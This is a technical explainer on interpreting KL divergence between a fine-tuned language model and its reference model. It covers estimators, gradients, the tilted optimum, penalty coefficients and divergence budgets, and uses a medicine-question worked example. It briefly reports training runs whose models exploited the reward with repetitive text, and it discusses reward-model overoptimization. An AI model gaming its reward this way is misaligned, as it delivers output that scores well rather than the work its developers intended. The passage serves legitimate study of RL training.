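# How to interpret KL divergence from the reference model in fine-tuning

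## What the divergence measures

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes a response to a prompt by drawing one token after another. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities, and researchers usually report the size of the change as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's and the reference model's probability distributions over responses. The policy is the model being trained, and the reference model is a fixed model, usually the checkpoint from which the training stage began.

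Developers fine-tune models in several ways, often one after another. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate a fixed set of example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The score can also come from a mechanical check, such as whether a math answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and training with it has become the main way to teach models to reason.

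In RLHF, the reward usually includes a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reference model. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that many recipes with verifiable rewards have dropped this penalty. Practitioners still track the KL during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

### One prompt, three responses

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

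KL(policy || reference) = Σ policy(y) × ln[ policy(y) / reference(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a prompt asks whether two medicines are safe together, and only three responses are possible. Fine-tuning has made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely.

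| Response | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.288 | 0.230 |
| No | 0.39 | 0.19 | −0.719 | −0.137 |
| Ask a pharmacist | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.094 |

The divergence is 0.094 nats. Individual terms can be negative, like the one for "no", but the sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

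*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes KL divergence as an expected amount of evidence. Suppose the policy wrote a response, but an observer doesn't know whether it came from the policy or the reference model. The divergence is the evidence for the policy that the observer can expect to gain from reading the response. In this example, the divergence is 0.094 nats, so one response moves even odds to about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. At 10 nats, a typical response would move them to about 22,000 to 1.

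### Why direction matters

Swapping the two models gives a different number. KL(policy || reference), the quantity just computed, is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(reference || policy), averages over the reference model's responses instead and is 0.108 nats in the medicine example. The two values are close because the change was modest. For small changes, both are approximately the same quadratic function of the change in the model's parameters.

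Forward and reverse KL differ greatly when the policy stops giving a response that the reference model sometimes gave. Suppose the policy never answers "ask a pharmacist", which the reference model did 1% of the time, and keeps the other two responses in their old proportion. Each remaining response is then 1/0.99 times as likely as before, so reverse KL is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Forward KL contains the term 0.01 × ln(0.01/0), so it is infinite.

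A language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so exact zeros arise mainly from sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens. But forward and reverse KL can differ even without exact zeros. If the policy still recommends a pharmacist one time in a million, forward KL is about 0.08 nats, roughly eight times the reverse KL.

The asymmetry is reversed for new behaviour. If the policy starts to give, 1% of the time, a response that the reference model would give once in a million, reverse KL is 0.08 and forward KL is 0.01. Lambert makes the same point in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, where he explains that the usual penalty is large when the policy puts substantial probability on something that is unlikely under the reference model. A low reverse KL is therefore decent evidence that the policy has added little that is foreign to the reference model,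 but poor evidence that it has lost nothing.

The names "forward" and "reverse" also cause confusion. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call KL(reference || policy) "reverse", the opposite of the usage here. Researchers also say that SFT minimizes forward KL, which is true because, as Lambert shows, the SFT loss equals the forward KL from the training data to the policy, plus a constant. That KL compares the policy with the training data. The policy's divergence from the reference model after SFT is a separate quantity, which one can measure in either direction.

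### Prompts, length and the choice of reference

The calculation above is for one prompt, but a reported divergence is an average over many. A policy that differs by 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand, and not at all on the rest, has an average divergence of 0.01 nats. An average over training prompts also doesn't measure the divergence on other prompts. In their theoretical work, Cohen and colleagues instead take the maximum over everything the model might observe, but nobody can compute that maximum for a real model.

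The KL divergence over a whole response also depends on the response's length. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the KL divergence over whole responses is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token, with the preceding text drawn from the policy. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 1 nat for a 100-token response and 10 nats for a 1,000-token response. If training doubles the length of responses without changing the divergence per token, the whole-response divergence also doubles.

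A KL of 0.01 and a KL of 10 may describe the same model, because 10 nats summed over a thousand-token response is 0.01 nats per token. The per-token average is easier to compare across tasks with different lengths, but it hides where the divergence occurs. The same 0.01 average might come from a slight change of style spread evenly over the thousand tokens or from a near-complete reversal of one decision at a single token.

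What the divergence measures also depends on the reference model. Lambert's chapter notes that this is most often the instruction-tuned model (a model after SFT on instructions and answers) but can also be an earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) changes the reference after each update, setting its parameters to a weighted average of their old values and the policy's current ones. A penalty against this moving reference limits how fast the policy changes, but the policy can still end up far from where it started. Lambert's lecture adds that developers training tool-using agents now worry less about drift from the starting model than about drift from the sampler, the slightly older or numerically different copy of the policy that generated the training responses. A logged "KL" in such a run may refer to either.

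KL divergences also cannot be added up across stages, because KL divergence is not a true distance. It is asymmetric and violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Cohen and colleagues prove this with coins. Suppose a trusted policy never outputs a 1, while a base policy and a proposed policy both output a 1 with probability ε/2, for some ε up to 1. The proposed policy's divergence from the base policy is zero, and the trusted policy's divergence from the base policy is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. Yet the proposed policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because it sometimes outputs a 1 and the trusted policy never does. With ε at 0.02, the trusted policy's divergence from the base policy is 0.01 nats, the same as for the missing pharmacist.

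The KL divergences of successive steps can add up to less than the total divergence, even when all of them are finite. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) uses two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 as a test case. When their means are 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.005 nats, and when they are 1 apart, it is 0.5 nats. Ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction would therefore log 0.05 nats in total but end 0.5 nats from the start. If a model is fine-tuned in several stages, each with a new reference model, the sum of the logged divergences can greatly understate the total change.

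### Estimating it from samples

Researchers can't compute the sum in the definition for a real model because there are too many possible responses, so they estimate it by sampling. The method in Lambert's chapter is to sample a response from the policy, add up the log-probabilities that each model assigns to its tokens, and subtract the reference model's total from the policy's. The average of this difference over many responses is an unbiased estimate of reverse KL.

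Schulman, the lead author of the widely used reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, compared this estimator with two others. Write r for reference(y)/policy(y), the ratio for a sampled response. Then

- k1 = −ln r, the plain log-ratio;
- k2 = ½ (ln r)²;
- k3 = (r − 1) − ln r.

In the medicine example they take these values:

| Sampled response | Chance of sampling it | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
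| Yes | 0.80 | 0.288 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| No | 0.19 | −0.719 | 0.259 | 0.334 |
| Ask a pharmacist | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.094 | 0.082 | 0.094 |

k1 has the right average but jumps between positive and negative values, so a small sample can even yield a negative divergence. k2 is never negative and varies less, at the price of a bias, here 12% too low. k3 adds to k1 a term, r − 1, whose average is zero and which tends to offset k1's swings. It is never negative and still has the right average.

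In Schulman's test with a true KL of 0.005 nats, the k1 estimator had a standard deviation 20 times the true value, while k2 and k3 each had one 1.42 times the true value. At a true KL of 0.5 nats, the gap was much smaller, with k1 at 2 times the true value and k2 and k3 at about 1.7, but the bias of k2 rose from 0.2% to 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2, and much training code adopted k3.

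That conclusion does not hold for every language model. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early model, to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per estimate, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 varied so much because of negative reviews, which the reference model often wrote and the policy almost never did. When a negative review appeared in the sample, r was enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing the ratio.

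The missing pharmacist shows the mechanism in miniature. The term r − 1 averages to zero only if the policy can still produce everything that the reference model can. When the policy drops the 1% response entirely, r is 0.99 for both survivors and k3 comes to 0.00005 nats, which is 200 times too small. If the policy keeps a one-in-a-million chance of that response, the average is correct again, but only because one sample in a million contributes nearly 10,000 nats. A log built on a few thousand samples would almost certainly show a divergence of nearly zero. (Amini and colleagues applied k3 to whole responses. Most training code applies it token by token, where the ratios are usually less extreme.)

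Their remedy is to sample a response, compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary, and then add up the positions. This estimate is unbiased, never negative, and provably no more variable than k1. In the film-review test, its standard deviation was 0.11. The main drawback is memory use, which Zhang and Ba reduce by summing exactly over only the most likely tokens and sampling from the rest.

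All of these methods require text sampled from the policy itself. According to PyTorch's TorchRL documentation, k3 is still non-negative on tokens from any other source, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. This caution applies to anyone who scores a fixed set of transcripts under two models and calls the result KL.

### When training differentiates the estimate

Training uses the gradient of the divergence, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce it. A good estimate of the divergence's value does not guarantee a good estimate of its gradient. The divergence depends on the policy through both the log-ratio and the distribution of responses it averages over. Software that differentiates an estimate treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it accounts only for the log-ratio.

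The correct gradient is the average of ln(policy/reference) × ∇ ln policy, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. Tang and Munos worked out the gradient that results from differentiating each estimator. The derivative of k1 doesn't depend on the reference model and averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without moving the policy towards the reference model. Differentiating k2, the biased estimator, gives exactly the correct gradient, while differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL.

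Another way to apply the penalty is to subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, without differentiating it. OpenAI's InstructGPT did this with k1, which gives the correct gradient. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, instead puts k3 in the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly the two methods pull the model back toward the reference. For a response that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model, the correct coefficient is 4.6 and the k3 coefficient is 0.99. For one that has become 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99. GRPO's penalty is therefore too weak on responses that fine-tuning has made much more likely, and far too strong when the model samples one that has become much less likely.

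In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with k1 and k3 in both positions. The table shows their results alongside the expected gradients for responses sampled from the current policy. The k2 row comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Estimator and position | Expected gradient | Training |
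|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable, best test results |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several penalty strengths |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | Stable, closer to the reference than k3 |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable, weaker test results |

With a light penalty, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss for Qwen by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%), so the advantage looks real, but it doesn't seem to be larger for one subject in general. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) gives similar evidence from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel. With k1, the estimate fell sharply below zero and the gradients grew uncontrollably,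 while with k2 both stayed smooth. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option in the verl library that combines the advantages of two estimators by reporting the value of k3 and applying the gradient of k2.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use a token-level loss or one that covers the whole response. Tang and Munos show that a loss built from token-level terms ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones, so it gives at best part of the gradient for whole responses. Zhang and Ba accept this but still recommend the token-level loss. They found that penalizing each token for all the divergence that follows it, as the full gradient does, did not help in long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards. Shah and colleagues got their best results with the whole-response loss, but they capped responses at 1,024 tokens in those runs. Each loss may be the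 better choice at the lengths where it was recommended, but neither experiment settles the question.

The KL divergence logged during training can differ from the one the penalty acts on. For example, a GRPO run may log an unbiased estimate of reverse KL while its penalty acts on forward KL. Two papers can also use the same penalty coefficient without constraining their models equally.

### The readings to be tested

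Researchers draw at least seven kinds of conclusion from the divergence between the policy and the reference model. The table shows which version of the divergence each conclusion usually relies on. Forgetting differs from the others because its best-known result uses forward KL on prompts from the new task, rather than the reverse KL in a reinforcement learning log.

| Reading | Direction | Prompts | Unit |
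|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty that keeps training in check | Reverse (in effect forward, with k3 in the loss) | Training prompts | Nats per response or per token |
| Budget that buys reward | Reverse | Training prompts | Nats per response |
| Measure of optimization pressure | Reverse | Prompts from the reward task | Nats per response |
| Guarantee of safety | Reverse | Worst case over all observations | Nats over all of the model's future actions |
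| Predictor of forgetting | Forward | Prompts from the new task | Nats per response |
| Sign of progress | Usually reverse | Training prompts | Nats per response or per token |
| Quantity for auditors | Either | The auditor's choice | Either |

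## Divergence as a penalty in the training objective

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes the KL divergence in the objective itself. For each prompt, training maximizes

J(policy) = E[reward(y)] − β × KL(policy || reference),

where E is the average over the policy's own responses y, and the positive number β is the price of one nat in units of reward.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues used this objective in *Sequence Tutor* (2016) to improve a network that composed melodies. They trained the network on existing music, froze a copy of it, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory while penalizing its KL divergence from the frozen one. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a prior policy. A simpler version of their method added only the frozen network's log-probability to the reward,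 so the optimal policy was deterministic, with one best next note in every situation. Subtracting the second copy's own log-probability as well turns the added term into a KL penalty, which favours varied output. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the objective to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using rewards learned from human judgments.

### The optimum is a tilted reference

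Suppose that training could reach any distribution over responses, and take a single prompt. The task is then to choose the probabilities policy(y) that maximize

Σ policy(y) × [reward(y) − β ln(policy(y)/reference(y))],

on the condition that they sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier c for the condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each policy(y) to zero gives

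reward(y) − β [ln(policy(y)/reference(y)) + 1] + c = 0.

Only the reward and the two probabilities vary from one response to another, so ln policy(y) equals ln reference(y) + reward(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

policy\*(y) = reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) over all responses. This operation is exponential tilting. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

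Solving the same formula for the reward gives reward(y) = β ln Z + β ln(policy\*(y)/reference(y)). After substituting this into the objective, the reference model cancels out:

J(policy) = β ln Z − β KL(policy || policy\*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to the tilted distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this still holds when the network can't represent the tilted distribution. The best reachable policy is then the one closest to the tilted distribution in reverse KL. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the identity to measure how far any policy falls short of the optimum. The gap is β times the policy's reverse KL to the tilted distribution.

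Training minimizes the policy's KL from the tilted distribution, which isn't logged because Z takes too much computation to calculate. Training logs usually show the policy's KL from the reference model instead, which starts at zero and normally rises. This rise is expected when optimization is working, at least until the policy is as far from the reference model as the tilted distribution is.

The table returns to the question about two medicines and gives the three responses rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

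| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| No | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Ask a pharmacist | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Expected reward | | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.56 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.15 | 2.31 |

At β = 1 the best response stays rare because the reference model almost never gave it. At β = 0.25 it becomes the most common. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for such reversals. The log-odds between two responses at the optimum equal their difference in reward divided by β, plus their log-odds under the reference model. "Ask a pharmacist" is 39 times less likely than "no" under the reference model and its reward is one point higher, so it overtakes "no" when β falls below 1/ln 39, or about 0.27.

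*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) notes that the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a reported β means little without the scale of the rewards.

The exponential form also depends on the direction of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a forward KL penalty the optimum is β × reference(y) / (Λ − reward(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.25, "ask a pharmacist" would get 83% instead of 58%, because forward KL increases little when a rare response becomes common. GRPO with k3 in the loss in effect penalizes forward KL token by token, so the exponential form doesn't exactly describe its target.

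### The Bayesian reading

The tilted formula has the shape of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior, exp(reward/β) as evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. In its main example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. The tilted distribution is then exactly the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive, and Z is the share of the reference model's output that is inoffensive. On this view, reinforcement learning with the penalty is a form of variational inference, which approximates a hard-to-compute posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution until its KL from the posterior is small.

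Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is part of the description of the desired model, rejecting the common view that it gives up some reward for safety. Without the penalty, the optimum is a model that produces only the highest-scoring text, which they argue nobody would want even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They add that maximizing reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, whereas other methods that minimize a divergence to a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. The claim about degenerate text looks weaker now that many recipes with verifiable rewards omit the penalty and still produce usable models.

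The algebra is correct, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for any positive β. But the proof holds for every reward function, so it can't show that a particular reward should be treated as evidence. A reward can be treated that way only if exp(reward/β) is proportional to the probability of some observation. A classifier's log-probability meets this condition. A preference model is a harder case. Ziegler and colleagues fitted theirs so that the difference between two scores was the log-odds of a labeler choosing one text over the other, but they then rescaled the scores to a variance of 1, so the differences no longer equaled those log-odds.

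β needs a justification too. If the reward is a log-probability, Bayes' rule requires β = 1. Setting β to 0.1 raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had returned the same verdict. A text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive then gets only 35% of the weight of one that is certainly inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β as the strength of the update: a weak penalty treats the observation as absolute truth, and a strong one makes the update modest. This gives β a meaning but not a value, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing it. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. It is hard to see why human judgments of Reddit summaries should be about three times as strong as evidence.

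The Bayesian reading seems right that the KL term helps define the target. But that target is a reasonable posterior only for some rewards and values of β, and developers rarely choose either with that in mind.

### Penalty, cap and controller

Instead of penalizing divergence, a developer can cap it by maximizing expected reward subject to an upper limit on the KL. β is the Lagrange multiplier of the cap, and for every cap that restricts the policy, some β gives the same optimum. At that optimum, β is the rate at which expected reward increases per additional nat of KL allowed. In the medicine example, going from β = 1 to β = 0.25 raises the KL by 2.17 nats and the expected reward by 0.87. That is 0.40 per nat, which lies between the two values of β, as expected.

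In practice the choice determines which number is a setting and which is a result. With a fixed β, the final KL depends on the reward, the reference model and chance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a target KL:

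error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, clipped to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the relative error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Clipping limits each change in β to 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used targets of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats was about 0.4 nats per token.

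When a run uses such a controller, its final KL mostly reflects the chosen target. The final β is more informative, because it indicates how strongly the reward was pushing the KL above that target. Selecting runs by their KL can also limit what the final KL reveals. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and discarded every run that ended above a KL of 20, because larger values had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. This cutoff guarantees that the remaining runs have a KL of at most 20, so their low KL is not a finding.

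For rewards that are either 1 or 0, Dymetman proposes choosing a target success rate and deriving β from it. To reach 90%, β should be 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A fixed β therefore leads to different success rates for different reference models. This method requires the developer to estimate the reference model's success rate, but a batch of its samples is enough for that.

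### Fluency and the reach of the reward model

Researchers have given several reasons for the penalty. Jaques and colleagues used it to retain what the network had learned from data, keep its output varied and guard against imperfect rewards. Ziegler and colleagues used it to encourage randomness and to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and relevant, since they had asked labelers to judge only style. Others use it to stabilize training.

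The mathematical case is strongest for fluency. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, tilting can't make any response, or class of responses, more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, so if one in a million of the reference model's responses is gibberish, at most about 2% of the optimal policy's responses are. With β = 0.01, the limit is e^100, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Learned reward models often have no fixed range, which weakens the guarantee further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, notes that a response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays impossible, but language models rarely assign exact zeros.

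The bound describes the optimal policy, and a trained policy may differ from it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a sentiment task with a known reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the tilting formula. After two million training continuations, their policies received clearly less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap.

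There is less support for the idea that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each, or about 20,000 texts, were enough to train the reward model. A kind of text that the reference model writes once in a million times was probably not among them. Yet by the calculation above, such text could make up 2% of the optimal policy's output if the reward model overrated it. The penalty discourages text that is unlikely under the reference model, but it doesn't depend on where the reward model is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting new human judgments on the policy's output during training, which they found important for summarization. The region where the reward model is reliable then moves with the policy, while the penalty is still measured from the original model.

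### Diversity and the collapse of the optimum

Whether the penalty preserves diversity is more contested. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the identity

−KL(policy || reference) = entropy of the policy + E[ln reference(y)].

The entropy term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The other term rewards it for choosing responses that are likely under the reference model. If the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, the tilted optimum does too. The paper concludes from this that the policy can't collapse onto a few responses.

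That conclusion is true only in a very weak sense, since a nonzero probability can still be negligible. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the better response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, so a policy that collapses in this case has solved the problem correctly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected reward and says that the KL term only opposes it, so preventing collapse takes careful tuning of β.

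Tuning β doesn't change the relative odds of responses that earn the same reward, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do. Their tilting factors are equal, so they keep the odds they had under the reference model. Suppose "no" and "ask a pharmacist" both count as correct and earn a reward of 1, while "yes" earns 0. "No" remains 39 times as likely as "ask a pharmacist", whether the penalty is strong or weak.

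GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The optimum keeps the starting model's odds between the two answers, so a run that produces only 2 has not reached that optimum, and some of the collapse must come from the training process.

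They change the target by adding a bonus for rarer responses among those above a reward threshold. The bonus is β times the difference in log-probability between a common good response and the rarer one, which makes all responses above the threshold equally likely at the optimum. For "ask a pharmacist", the bonus would be β × ln 39. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended questions, with a reverse KL penalty, the gains over a similar algorithm without the bonus were about as large as the standard errors.

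#### Binary rewards as β goes to zero

Dymetman works out how the optimum changes as β shrinks towards zero when every response is either correct or incorrect. With no penalty, all policies that always answer correctly are equally good, including one that always repeats the same answer. Any positive β makes the optimum unique. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the result of sampling from the reference model and discarding incorrect responses. The filtered model has the smallest KL from the reference model of any policy that is always correct. In the medicine example, it answers "no" 97.5% of the time and "ask a pharmacist" 2.5% of the time.

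The filtered model's KL from the reference model is −ln A, where A is the reference model's success rate. That is 0.92 nats in the example, where A is 0.40, and would be 2.3 nats if A were 0.10. A policy that has moved much further on such a task has changed in ways that correctness didn't require. A KL cap above −ln A therefore doesn't restrict the optimum, and a controller with a KL target above that level would keep lowering β as long as the policy stayed close to the optimum.

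The penalty may favor the filtered model only very slightly. A policy that always answers "no" has a KL of 0.94 nats, only 0.03 more than the filtered model, although it has lost the other correct answer. This changes the objective by 0.03β, which any small gain in accuracy from concentrating on one answer would outweigh.

Dymetman argues that such gains are common, because a network can easily memorize one correct answer but may be unable to represent the filtered model. In a toy test, the responses were the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy could see only the previous token when choosing the next. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. This policy is far more limited than a transformer, which can look back at the first token, so the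 size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to transformers. However, a toy policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

Matrenok and colleagues change the objective to reward having at least one correct answer among k attempts. They prove that the optimum is again a tilted reference, but with a different β for each prompt: the original β divided by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. For k = 4, the effective β is 250 times the original on a prompt with a 90% success rate, and about a third of the original on one with a 10% success rate. The policy therefore stays close to the reference model on easy problems and moves further from it on hard ones. In their experiments on mathematics and code, this objective matched a method that needs several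 responses per prompt, using a fraction of the compute. The optimal policy still has the same odds between correct answers to the same prompt as the reference model.

### Stability during training

The formula for the optimum describes where training should end, not how it gets there, so it does not directly support the claim that the penalty stabilizes training. That evidence has to come from experiments, and it is mixed. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a Gemma 4 model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. In a second run, β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept improving well after the first run had stalled. This fits Dymetman's finding that gradually reducing β helps, though the comparison covers only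 one model.

*ARMOR* (2026) found that a reverse KL penalty, with either the k2 or the k3 estimator, was not enough to keep training both stable and improving. The policy could collapse onto a few shortcut solutions that already existed in the reference model, which increased reverse KL only slightly but forward KL much more. With β = 1, the penalty limited both useful and harmful changes.

A KL penalty can make training unstable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied agents outside language modelling, using a reference policy whose average action earned 60% of the best possible performance. As the experimenters reduced the reference policy's randomness while keeping its average action fixed, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and the agent's returns dropped or stopped improving.

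## Divergence as a budget: how much change a given amount allows

A divergence budget of K nats means that KL(policy || reference), usually averaged over prompts, can be at most K. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe KL as "a resource to be spent". Researchers often compare training methods by the reward they reach at the same KL.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, enforces a total divergence budget of K nats as the model generates text. Each token gets an allowance of K divided by the maximum length, and any unused allowance carries over. With a budget of 10 nats for 1,000 tokens, the allowance is 0.01 nats per token. If the first 100 tokens follow the reference model exactly, the next one may diverge by up to 1.01 nats.

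Two inequalities limit how much fine-tuning can change a model within a KL divergence of K nats from the reference model. One bounds the probability of an event, such as a correct answer, and the other bounds the mean reward.

### The cost of changing a probability

Suppose that an event has probability p under the reference model and q under the policy. Then

KL(policy || reference) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

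The right-hand side is the binary divergence, which is the KL divergence between two biased coins. To derive the inequality, sort the responses into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't. For a response in the first group, the ratio policy(y)/reference(y) is q/p times the ratio of the two models' probabilities within that group. The second group works the same way, with (1 − q)/(1 − p). Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's responses gives an exact identity, which appears in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026):

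KL = binary divergence + q × (KL within the event) + (1 − q) × (KL outside the event).

The last two terms are never negative, so dropping them leaves the inequality. It is a case of the data-processing inequality, which means that transforming data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart (*Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, 2016).

In the medicine example, fine-tuning raised the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.80. The binary divergence for that change is 0.0915 nats, and the full divergence is 0.0935. The remaining 0.002 nats come from the other two responses, because "ask a pharmacist" rose from 2.5% to 5% of the answers other than "yes".

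The table gives the minimum cost of raising a success rate to 90% or 100%.

| Success rate under the reference | Nats to reach 90% | Nats to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 5.89 | 6.91 |

These divergences are small, and each is a total for the whole response, whatever its length. One nat is enough to raise a success rate from 1% to about 36%, or from 50% to 100%. For a 1,000-token response, going from 50% to 90% could take as little as 0.0004 nats per token.

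The required divergence grows as correct answers become rarer, but only logarithmically. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the inequality to mathematics problems and warns that training on the best of many samples can implicitly violate the trust region, the limit on how far a policy should move from its reference.

The inequality also holds when success rate and KL are both averaged over the same set of prompts, but the minimum KL actually needed may then be much higher than the inequality gives. Suppose the reference model always solves half of the problems in a test and solves each of the others 0.1% of the time, for an average of about 50%. To raise the average to 90%, the fine-tuned model must solve the hard half 80% of the time, which requires at least 5.0 nats on each of those problems, or 2.5 nats averaged over the test. The 0.37 nats in the table would be enough only if every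 problem started near 50%.

Pinsker's inequality is a simpler but weaker bound that follows from the same argument, as *ThinkSafe* (2026) shows. Under this bound, no event's probability can change by more than √(K/2). When K is 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it no longer restricts the change.

### The cheapest way to succeed every time

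For a policy that always succeeds, q is 1 and the identity becomes

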